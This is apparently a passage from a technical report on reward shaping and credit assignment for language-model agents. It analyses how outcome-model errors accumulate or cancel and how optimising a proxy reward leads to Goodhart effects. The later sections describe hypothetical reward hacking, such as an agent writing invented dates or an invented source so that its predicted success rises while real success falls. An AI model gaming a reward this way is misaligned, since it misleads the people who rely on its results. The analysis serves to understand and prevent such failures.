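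The agents could in principle have gained net reward by cycling. If the belief rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and falls back over two turns, the agent earns 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.051, which is less than the 0.10 penalty for those turns. But the reward exceeds the penalty whenever the belief rises by a factor of more than e (about 2.7) during the cycle. Going from 0.01 to 0.03 and back, for example, would earn 0.11. The turn penalty therefore rules out a net gain from cycling only while the agent's belief is fairly high, and in this game it usually starts very low.

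The agents don't seem to have learned to cycle. The number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions both fell faster with ΔBelief-RL than with StarPO. The way the method assigns credit probably helps. A turn that lowers the belief gets no belief reward and no share of the next turn's rise. If other games in the group made progress at that turn, its credit is below average, so the agent has little reason to learn to lower the belief before raising it again. The game also makes cycling hard because the answers are mostly truthful and stay visible to the agent, repeated questions are penalised, and there are only 20 turns.

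The same feature limits what we can learn about telescoping from the comparison. The unaltered gains would telescope if the method added them up over a game, but it never does, so removing the negative gains did not give up any guarantee that telescoping would provide. The poor performance of the unaltered gains is evidence that a few very large negative values can ruin training. None of the five treatments used changes in probability, which always lie between −1 and 1, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a bounded reward with negative gains would have been just as stable.

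The turn penalty had the largest effect of the additions meant to stabilise training, which is also a little puzzling, because subtracting the average cancels a constant deduction from every game at the same turn. The penalty can make a difference only if some games have already finished by that turn, or if its size depends on the length of the game. In either case the benefit would come from comparing shorter games with longer ones, and the penalty might do nothing if copied into another system.

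Positive-only rewards look riskier for an agent that searches the web, particularly if its credit for each search includes all later gains. The agent can choose what it reads, and pages contradict one another. A search that turned up a misleading page would not be penalised, and it would earn credit when a better page restored the agent's belief in the right answer.

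## How errors in step rewards reach the value estimates

If an outcome model predicts 0.50 instead of 0.30 after the misspelt search, the misspelling gets 0.20 too much reward and the next step gets 0.20 too little, so the attempt's total is unchanged. If a model that scores each step separately overrates the misspelling by the same 0.20, no later step offsets the error, and the total is 0.20 too high. A four-step attempt can contain only a few such errors, but over 50 steps they can add up to more than the reward for success.

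### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

Consider an attempt of 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, in which success is worth 1 and the checker's verdict arrives at the end. The correct extra reward for each step is the discounted difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the shaping theorem, with a terminal potential of zero. A designer could train a model to predict this gain directly, much as process reward models score steps one by one. If the model overrates every step by ε, the value of the starting state is too high by

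$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. With ε at 0.02, the error is 0.79, which is more than the discounted value of a correct answer after 50 steps (0.61). With no limit on the number of steps, it reaches 2.0.

A constant bias does no harm if every attempt lasts 50 steps, because it raises every total by the same 0.79. If the agent can choose how long to take, however, the bias can favour slower attempts. A correct answer after 10 steps earns 0.91 plus 0.19 from the bias, or 1.10, while a correct answer after 50 steps earns 0.61 plus 0.79, or 1.40. These totals omit the starting potential, which is the same for both. The agent therefore has a reason to take five times as long as it needs. A bias can also depend on how the agent works. If the model overrates one way of working by 0.02 per step and underrates another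 by 0.02, the totals for two equally good 50-step attempts differ by 1.58.

Errors that vary at random do less damage. If they are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation of the total error is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2T}}{1-\gamma^2}}\approx 0.11$$

A trained network makes the same error each time it scores the same step. These errors partly cancel within an attempt, but averaging over repeated attempts does not remove them.

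Now suppose the designer calculates the gains from a single outcome model whose predictions are never wrong by more than 0.02. If $e_t$ is the error in the prediction for state $t$, the reward for a step is wrong by $\gamma e_{t+1}-e_t$, which can be as much as 0.04. Each step reward can therefore be twice as wrong as under the direct model. But the errors telescope along with the predictions:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma e_{t+1}-e_t\big)=\gamma^T e_T-e_0$$

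The total is wrong by at most 0.02 × (1 + 0.605), or 0.032. If the terminal potential is zero, $e_T$ disappears too, leaving only the error in the first prediction, which is the same for every policy.

If the prediction errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error in each step reward has a standard deviation of about 0.028. Neighbouring step rewards share a prediction, so their errors have a correlation of about −0.5 and mostly cancel when the rewards are added. The error in the 50-step total therefore has a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.16 if the step errors were independent.

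Plain differences, without the γ in front of the new prediction, also keep the error small. Their discounted errors add up to

$$-e_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}e_t+\gamma^{T-1}e_T$$

The absolute weights on the errors sum to exactly 2, so the total error is at most 0.04, however long the attempt lasts. If the true outcome replaces the final prediction, the limit falls to 0.028, of which at most 0.008 can differ between policies. The main fault in plain differences is still that they change the agent's objective by rewarding it for holding a high prediction. Even with a perfect outcome model, this reward comes to 0.23 over 50 steps at a steady 0.60, about 30 times the prediction error that can affect the agent's choices.

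| Step reward | Largest error in one step | Largest error in the 50-step total | Part that depends on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain predicted directly | 0.020 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Discounted difference, learned final prediction | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Discounted difference, terminal potential of zero | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Plain difference, learned final prediction | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

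The last column counts only prediction errors. Keeping a learned final prediction also changes the objective, even when the prediction is accurate.

The comparison is a little unfair to the direct model, because predicting a gain to within 0.02 isn't as difficult as predicting a probability to within 0.02. A model that evaluates only the step might estimate the gain more accurately than two separate predictions of success could. But it would have to be much more accurate, with an error below about 0.0005 per step, to keep a constant bias from adding more than 0.02 over 50 steps.

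### How common adjustments bring the errors back

Rewarding only increases in the predicted chance of success turns prediction noise into positive reward. Suppose the true chance never changes during an attempt, and the outcome model's errors are independent between steps and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The differences between successive predictions then average zero, but counting decreases as zero raises the average reward to 0.011 per step. An agent that makes no progress for 50 steps therefore collects about 0.56.

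Errors also don't cancel when each gain has its own baseline. IG-Search compares the score after each search with the score for random documents, so an error in one score does not reappear with the opposite sign in the next reward. Any error left after the comparison can therefore accumulate across searches.

Chen and colleagues rescale the gains at each turn to a common spread, add up those still to come, and divide the sum by the square root of the number of gains in it. They reason that the variance of a sum grows in proportion to the number of terms if the terms are roughly independent. But gains that share predictions are not independent. If prediction noise made up most of each gain, neighbouring gains would have a correlation of −0.5, and the variance of their undiscounted sum would not grow at all. Dividing by the square root would then needlessly halve the credit of a turn with four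 gains to come. Chen and colleagues also note that one very informative search leaves less for the next to find, which is another source of negative correlation. In their ablation, the division raised average accuracy on questions that need several facts from 46.27% to 46.71%, an improvement too small to show that the independence assumption holds.

### From a wrong value to a wrong decision

An error in a value matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose every step reward is wrong by at most ε and the agent finds the policy that is best under the wrong rewards. Two lemmas from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, together limit how much worse that policy can be than the truly best one. Write $V$ for true values, $\hat V$ for values under the wrong rewards, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the one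 the agent finds. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the wrong rewards. Each of the others is at most ε/(1 − γ), the largest error that can build up in a value. At worst, the errors understate the best policy's value by this amount and overstate the chosen policy's value by the same amount.

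With ε at 0.02 and γ at 0.99, the limit on the loss is 4.0, or 1.58 over 50 steps. Neither limit is useful when success is worth 1, because an agent can't lose more than 1 anyway. To guarantee a loss below 0.10 over 50 steps, the error in each reward would have to be below about 0.0013. The result also assumes that training finds the exact best policy for the inaccurate rewards, and language model training doesn't do that.

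An agent may instead act *greedily* on a value function, choosing whichever action leads to the best combination of immediate reward and predicted next value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every prediction is within ε of the value under the best policy, the greedy agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

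The proof starts from the state with the greatest loss, $L$. At worst, the model's estimate is ε too low for the result of the best action and ε too high for the result of the chosen action, so this one decision adds up to 2γε to the loss. The loss from the next state onward is at most $L$, and it is discounted by γ. Therefore $L\le 2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma L$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound, which is 3.96 with the same numbers. If the immediate rewards are also wrong by up to α, the bound rises to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ).

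This result assumes that the agent can compare all its actions and knows the probability that each will lead to each next state. It also measures error against the value under the best policy, whereas an outcome model normally predicts the current policy's chance of success. In the bridge example, the current policy starts with a 0.20 chance of success. If the best policy had a 0.90 chance, even a perfect outcome model for the current policy would have an ε of at least 0.70.

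The argument is more useful when it compares the greedy agent with the policy whose success the model predicts. If the predictions are within ε of that policy's true values, a greedy choice that looks at least as good as the policy's own choice can be at most 2γε worse. Acting greedily therefore makes the agent at most 2γε/(1 − γ) worse than that policy, and no worse if the predictions are perfect.

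### Why these limits are usually loose

Small prediction errors can add up to a large loss for a greedy agent. In one simple task, the agent can take a careful action at each step, which leaves its chance of success unchanged, or a careless one, which lowers the chance by 0.039. The outcome model estimates the chance of success if the agent is careful from then on. Its estimate is 0.02 too low after a careful action and 0.02 too high after a careless one, so the predicted chance is always 0.001 higher for the careless action. An agent that starts with a chance of 1 and always chooses the action with the higher prediction has a chance of 0.025 after 25 steps.

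The task is contrived because every error has the worst possible size and direction at every step. In most tasks, the options at many steps differ too much for such errors to reverse their order. After the first step of the bridge example, spelling the second name correctly would have raised the chance of success to 0.60, while misspelling it lowered the chance to 0.30. The outcome model would have to be wrong by at least 0.15 about one of these results to reverse their order.

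Bounds based only on the size of errors also ignore cancellation. Discounted differences from an outcome model can be wrong by almost 0.04 per step, so the general result for wrong rewards allows a loss of up to 3.1 over 50 steps. The actual loss is zero if the terminal potential is zero and training finds the best policy. Similarly, in a task that never ends, a constant bias of 0.02 in every reward raises every policy's value by 2.0 and changes no decision. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) obtains potentially tighter bounds by allowing the per-step costs to be rescaled and shifted before comparing policies. It also weights errors by state instead of using only the largest one.

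Similar problems arise when the agent has a wrong model of how its environment behaves. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) found that the usual bounds on the resulting value error are quite loose, and uninformative at high discount factors, because their derivation handles the compounding of probability errors poorly. They derived a replacement that can't be tightened, even by a constant factor.

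*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) constructs a task in which acting greedily on slightly wrong predictions causes a loss proportional to γε/(1 − γ). No proof can therefore give a much smaller limit on the loss for greedy agents without further assumptions, such as clear differences between good and bad actions.

### Why the rewards have to be summed to the end

The same predictions that make the greedy agent fail in the careful-or-careless task do no harm if each action's credit includes every later reward, because the errors in the intermediate predictions cancel when the rewards are added up. The rewards for an attempt that is careful throughout add up to 1 minus the first prediction, while those for an attempt with 25 careless steps add up to an average of 0.025 minus the same prediction.

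If the credit covers only one turn, the errors don't cancel. The error in that credit is $\gamma e_{t+1}-e_t$. The $e_t$ term is the same for every action available in state $t$, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The $\gamma e_{t+1}$ term comes from the state the action led to, and that action's credit includes all of it. The next reward contains the opposite error, but it is credited to the next action, which didn't cause it, so the misspelt search keeps its undeserved 0.20.

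*CIGPO* assigns credit in this way. It places each information gain on the last token of its own turn, does not use discounted returns, and rescales the gains and the final rewards separately. If the scorer overrates a document, the credit for choosing it rises, and later turns do not cancel the increase. ΔBelief-RL also credits each gain only to the turn that produced it. Both methods depend on how accurately the scorer compares the possible results of a single action.

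A model can make these comparisons well even if all its predictions are too high, because overrating every result of the next action by the same amount doesn't change the order of the actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' argument for using a network with memory also applies here. If the errors before and after a step each have a standard deviation of 0.02 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.009. But the errors that differ between competing actions matter most, and smooth predictions along one attempt don't show that these errors are small.

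Between one turn and the whole attempt, a designer can add up $k$ steps of reward. The sum then contains the error

$$\gamma^k e_{t+k}-e_t$$

In the careful-or-careless task, two steps are enough to put the careful choice ahead, by 0.039. The model's error depends only on the latest action, so whatever the agent does next adds the same error to both choices. Errors that persist across steps are harder to remove. If the outcome model overrates every attempt that contains a certain phrase, writing the phrase raises all later predictions, and only the true outcome at the end can remove the effect.

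Sun and colleagues studied agents that choose a policy by its rewards over the next $k$ steps plus a prediction for the state reached after them. They proved a limit on the loss that is proportional to γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). Singh and Yee's argument gives the same result with a factor of 2, because the agent relies on a prediction only once every $k$ steps. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.02, the limit falls from 3.96 for one step to 0.38 for 10 steps and 0.06 for 50. In a task that always ends within 50 steps, looking 50 steps ahead reaches the true outcome, so the loss is zero.

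### What a shorter horizon buys

Summing the step rewards to the end of an attempt removes the model's errors but brings back the randomness from later steps. After the misspelt search, the chance of success is 0.30, and estimating it from actual results with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 525 attempts. With fewer attempts, an outcome model that is wrong by 0.02 gives a better estimate than the results do. However, the model's error pushes the policy in the same direction at every update, while the random error varies between updates.

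Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to choose any point between these extremes. Their *heuristic* $h$ is a prior guess at the value of each state, a role that an outcome model can fill. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the future comes from experience and how much from the guess. The reward and the discount factor become

$$\tilde r=r+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'),\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

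When λ is 1, the agent solves the original problem, and when λ is 0, it considers only the immediate reward and the prediction for the next state. A designer can get the same blend, up to a further shaping term, by keeping γ in the shaping formula and training the agent with the lower discount λγ. Generalised advantage estimation, a common way to calculate advantages, weights its predictions in the same way.

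The model's errors enter each action's estimated return as

$$\gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,e_{t+j+1}$$

The total weight on the errors is $c=\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. If the agent finds the best policy for the blended problem, the errors can mislead each choice by at most 2cε, and the loss that follows gets the same weight. The greatest loss therefore satisfies $L\le 2c\varepsilon+cL$, which gives

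$$L\le\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This limit equals the one Singh and Yee found when λ = 0, and it is zero when λ = 1. The table shows the results for a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.02 and a task with no time limit. A lasting error stays at 0.02 after the action that causes it, while a fluctuating error is random and independent at each step.

| λ | Effective horizon in steps | Lasting error in an action's return | Fluctuating error (standard deviation) | Limit on the loss |
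|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 3.96 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting λ at 0.95 removes most of the fluctuating error but leaves 83% of the lasting error. The outcome model's most harmful errors therefore remain, but the returns look smooth and stable, so a designer might think the errors are gone.

Cheng and colleagues derived a looser limit, (1 − λγ)²ε/(1 − γ)², on the loss that comes from using the heuristic. It is 0.71 at λ = 0.95 and 200 at λ = 0. At λ = 1 it is still 0.02, although the heuristic then has no effect. But their limit also covers policies that have not finished learning, for which they count the remaining loss separately.

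They also found that underestimates matter along the path the best policy would take, because they make good states look unattractive, while overestimates matter wherever the learning agent might go. A heuristic avoids the problem with overestimates if every state has at least one action whose immediate reward plus discounted next prediction is no lower than the current prediction. An exact prediction of any policy's success meets this condition, even if the policy is weak, because the policy's own actions produce the predicted success.

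How predictions change from state to state can matter more than their level. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a row of ten states in which an agent must accept a small loss to reach the best long-term reward. A short-sighted policy did better than a random policy from the starting state, but its value function made a bad heuristic. The random policy's value function made a good one because its values rose in the right direction.

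### Shortening the horizon without a prediction

Lowering the discount factor without putting a prediction in its place can also help. Jiang and colleagues studied agents that estimate how an environment works from limited data and then plan as if the estimate were correct. In their analysis, planning with a discount factor γ below the true one, γₑ, has a cost of at most

$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

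where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A separate term, for mistakes in the estimated environment, shrinks as γ falls. Part of the reason is that a short-sighted agent has fewer policies to choose from. If it considers only the immediate reward and there are no ties, a single policy can be best, whatever the environment does next. With more choices, the agent is more likely to find a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data.

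In a test on 1,000 small random environments with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose as the agent received more data. No fixed value worked best for every amount of data, but cross-validation, which chooses a value by testing each candidate on data left out of the estimate, came close to the best fixed choice each time.

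The benefit doesn't automatically carry over to step rewards. With the direct model from the 50-step example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the accumulated bias by a factor of four, from 0.79 to 0.20, but it cuts the discounted value of a correct answer after 50 steps by a factor of more than 100, from 0.61 to 0.006. Early in the attempt, the agent therefore depends almost entirely on the learned rewards. With correctly discounted differences and a terminal potential of zero, the outcome model already has no effect on the ranking of policies, so lowering γ everywhere doesn't reduce that effect.

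Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a shorter horizon works well when a good prediction accounts for the rewards beyond it. They trained simulated robots using heuristics learned from the returns of earlier policies, and repeated each final experiment 30 times. Learning was usually much faster, although the gain was minor for one robot and another may have settled on a worse way of moving. A heuristic that was zero everywhere gave no improvement over the same algorithm without a heuristic. Ordinary reward shaping, which left the horizon unchanged, did worse than no shaping.

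A hopping robot performed best when λ stayed close to 0.95, and its performance dropped when λ went above 0.98. But the method generally raises λ towards 1 as the agent gathers experience, so that a flawed heuristic can guide early learning without determining the final policy. In most of these tests the robots received many rewards along the way, so the same settings may not suit a language model that receives one verdict at the end.

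The loss from using a short horizon depends on the task. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) criticises the earlier limits for leaving this out. Its own limit depends on how much the value differs between states and how strongly the agent's actions affect which state comes next. If actions don't affect later states, the agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. A search agent doesn't meet this condition, because its first query can determine which pages it finds later.

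Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons may suit agents that can't observe the whole state, because actions have less effect on what the agent can distinguish when information is hidden. Language agents often can't observe the whole state, but the experiments used small random problems with two actions, so they don't show how far ahead a language agent should look.

### What a learned critic adds

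Algorithms such as PPO train a *critic*, a network that predicts the agent's future return from each state. They use its predictions to calculate advantages without waiting for every attempt to end. A critic can learn from complete returns (Monte Carlo learning) or from its own predictions (temporal-difference learning). In temporal-difference learning, the critic's target for a state is the reward for the next step plus γ times its prediction for the following state.

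An accurate critic can restore the cancellation that one-turn credit loses. Suppose the rewards are correctly discounted differences of an outcome model's predictions $\hat\Phi$, plus the true outcome. The correct value of a state under these rewards is $V-\hat\Phi$, where $V$ is its ordinary value. If the critic has learned this exactly, the advantage for a single turn is

$$r+\gamma\hat\Phi(s')-\hat\Phi(s)+\gamma\big(V(s')-\hat\Phi(s')\big)-\big(V(s)-\hat\Phi(s)\big)=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

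The outcome model's predictions, including their errors, have all disappeared because the critic has learned that a high prediction now means lower rewards later, and it subtracts the difference. With the direct model, a perfect critic does not remove the errors. It learns the value of the biased rewards, and in the 50-step example it correctly predicts the unwanted 0.79.

In practice, the critic has errors of its own. Training the critic on its own predictions can hide these errors, because the training loss measures only how closely neighbouring predictions agree. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.50 throughout a 50-step attempt, and there is no discounting. The critic's last prediction is 0.51, and each earlier one is 0.01 higher than the next. Every prediction is within 0.01 of its target, yet the first is 1.00, which is 0.50 too high.

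A critic's mismatch with its target acts exactly like an error in a directly predicted reward. If $d(s)$ is the amount by which the prediction for state $s$ exceeds its average target, the critic's values are the correct values for a task with an extra reward of $d(s)$ at each step. The errors therefore add up in the same way, and if no mismatch exceeds $d$, the error in a value is at most

$$\frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

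Measuring ε requires knowing the best policy's values. Singh and Yee use the corresponding result for those values to replace ε with a quantity that an algorithm can estimate, but this adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The limit on a greedy agent's loss becomes 2γd/(1 − γ)², as derived in the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023). With a mismatch d of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 396 on a scale where success is worth 1. According to the notes, even the original limit, with a single factor of 1/(1 − γ), is probably loose.

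The critic's errors also depend on which states it trains on. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy analysed critics that group states and give every state in a group the same value. Such a critic can't be right about every state, so the states with the most weight in training influence its values most. The bounds on the policy's performance loss were better when each state's weight matched how often the resulting policy visited it. This favours training the critic on recent attempts by the current policy instead of a collection of old ones, although a language-model critic is far more complicated than those Van Roy analysed.

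Training on complete returns avoids the build-up of small mismatches. If the critic predicts the true average returns to within 0.02, its error stays within 0.02 whether the attempt has 5 steps left or 50. But the targets are noisy, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of states affected by a delayed reward can grow exponentially with the delay. Many systems therefore mix the two kinds of target, using a weight like the λ of Cheng and colleagues. However the targets are mixed, the calibration test by step number also works for a critic. In the example with the steadily rising errors, it would reveal the 0.50 error at the first step, which would seem to be only 0.01 judging by the training loss.

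## Why optimising the estimate can lower the real outcome

Error bounds show how much damage errors of a given size could do, but they leave out how training selects for errors. An action can have a high predicted gain either because it is good or because the outcome model overestimates it, so a search for high predictions also favours actions with overestimated gains.

### Picking the best-looking of four steps

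Suppose the agent in the bridge example can choose among four searches. Their true gains and the outcome model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The predicted gain is the true gain plus the error, so its standard deviation is 0.071. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the search that looks best has an expected predicted gain of 0.073.

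Its expected real gain is only 0.036. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If $G$ is the true gain and $M$ the predicted one, and both average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the true gains and the errors. Errors supply half of the variation in this example, so they also supply half of whatever the selection appears to gain. A perfect model would have found a search worth 0.051 on average. The errors cost the agent 0.015 of real progress and added 0.036 of imaginary progress.

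Over ten steps with independent errors, the predicted gains add up to 0.73 and the real gains to 0.36. An agent that started with a 0.20 chance of success would have an estimated chance of 0.93 but an actual chance of 0.56.

Telescoping removes most of the overestimate, because each step subtracts the previous step's error, so only the last error remains. The predicted total drops from 0.73 to 0.40, but the real total stays at 0.36. The agent chose each search by comparing the predictions for the four states it could reach, and subtracting the error afterwards doesn't change that choice.

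| What the agent chooses | Errors | Predicted gain | Real gain | Real gain with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 at each of ten steps | Independent | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Best of 4 at each of ten steps | Telescoping | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Best of 4 complete ten-step attempts | Independent | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Best of 4 complete ten-step attempts | Telescoping | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

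When the agent chooses among complete attempts, telescoping improves the choice because the intermediate errors cancel in the totals. But choosing at every step gains more than twice as much when both methods examine 40 steps, so step-by-step guidance can be worth using even when it is flawed.

Calibration would remove the imaginary progress, at least at first. If the model halved its predicted gains, the top-ranked search would have an expected prediction of 0.036, matching its expected real gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, recommends the same cure for this kind of error: "just use Bayes". But halving every prediction leaves the same search on top, so the real gain doesn't improve. The correction changes the choice only when the typical error differs between searches. For example, a predicted gain of 0.10 with a typical error of 0.05 is corrected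 to 0.050, which is lower than the corrected value of 0.069 for a predicted gain of 0.08 with a typical error of 0.02.

### Lost benefit and real harm

Every agent in the table does better than it would by choosing at random, so the errors waste part of the benefit but do no harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of harm from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Under this definition, a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's policy before training, is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. An agent whose true reward has passed its peak but is still higher than when it started has therefore lost some of the benefit but has not been harmed.

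Errors can do harm when they are related to the true gains. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that the two are independent. If $c$ is their covariance, the real share of a large selected gain becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2+c}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_e^2+2c}$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi state this for errors that vary less than the true gains, which makes the share always positive. If the errors vary more than the true gains, the share can be negative. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of −0.75 with the true gains, perhaps because the model overrates confident writing and the agent writes most confidently when it has checked least. The predicted gains then have the same spread as before, so the highest of four predicted gains again averages 0.073, but the expected real gain from that search is −0.018.

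An outcome model this bad would be easy to catch, because its predictions would be negatively correlated with the true gains from the start. As long as predicted and true gains keep the same joint normal distribution, harder selection makes a benefit or a loss bigger but never turns one into the other. Training can help at first and do harm later only if that distribution changes during training.

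### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

The four-search example shows *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Similarly, a basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get some tall players who are bad at basketball.

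In *extremal* Goodhart, selection favours extreme cases, where the usual relationship between the estimate and the real outcome no longer holds. The model may have learned a simplified rule that was good enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship may change beyond some point. Suppose an outcome model learned from attempts with one to four searches, in which more searches usually meant more success. It may predict a very high chance of success for an attempt with 40 searches, even though the last 30 found nothing.

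*Causal* Goodhart arises when the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, attempts whose notes list two opening dates succeed more often, because the agent has usually found the dates. An agent that learns to write down any two dates raises its predicted chance of success without becoming more likely to succeed.

In the *adversarial* form, an agent with its own goals knows about the measure and acts on that knowledge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

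Different tests reveal different forms of error. Fresh attempts by the starting policy reveal regressional error, because the noise is already present in them. They won't reveal an extremal error, because the starting policy never makes 40 searches. They can also miss a causal error, because the notes do predict success in those attempts. To find a causal error, a designer has to add two invented dates to the notes and see whether the prediction rises.

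### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so huge errors occasionally occur.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that when a measure equals the goal plus an independent error, the effect of optimising the measure depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the goal and the measure stay positively correlated among the top scorers through a great deal of optimisation. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal that has a maximum, the goal rises and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative,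 and further optimisation is harmful.

They also offer a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14%, or about the best of seven, may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case where the error tended to be largest when the goal was lowest. Optimising the measure then drove the goal to its minimum, and did so faster when the error's tail was *lighter*. If the errors depend on the goal, the thickness of the tail isn't enough to predict the effect of optimising the measure.

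Designers often try to limit the damage by keeping the trained policy close to its starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any level of proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that level within that limit.

The construction is simple. The policy behaves almost exactly as before, but on rare occasions produces something with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1, and the policy raises the chance of an error above $t$ to $1/t$:

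| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | Rise in average reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

The reward stays high while the KL divergence goes towards zero. Under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 1.5 would require a KL divergence of at least 1.5 nats. The designer sees a large improvement in the reward, but the real outcome barely changes, because 999 attempts in 1,000 are the same as under the starting policy.

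By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality rises without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty. This can fail if the errors depend on quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality. In their example, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between -1 and 1, and all other answers have no error. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks answers from this middle range that have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the selected answers ends up at 0, but it actually approaches 1, because those answers concentrate near the top of the range. It can't go above 1, however high the score gets.

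Their measurements of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point and gained only about 0.02 in reward.

This gives a designer another reason to prefer gains in probability to gains in log probability, because gains in probability are bounded, which limits the size of any single error. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a reward can distort the objective, as it would for a stock trader whose rare large losses matter most. This concern doesn't apply when the true objective is a result of 0 or 1. Still, a bounded prediction can be wrong by almost 1, which is enough to mislead an agent that seeks out states with such errors.

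### Why a small average error guarantees little

Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and in one attempt in 1,000 it invents a source that gives an exact date. The outcome model then predicts a 0.95 chance of success, when the true chance is 0.05. Its predictions are accurate everywhere else, so its mean squared error on the policy's own attempts is 0.0008, and it would pass almost any test.

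Suppose the designer samples $n$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest prediction, and that nothing else scores as high as the invented source. The selected attempt contains the invented source 1.6% of the time with 16 attempts, 14% with 148, 63% with 1,000, and almost always with 5,000. At 5,000 attempts, real success has fallen from 20% to about 5%, while the predicted chance of success is 95%. Reinforcement learning can reach the same result without thousands of attempts at one question, because each time it rewards inventing a source, that behaviour becomes more common.

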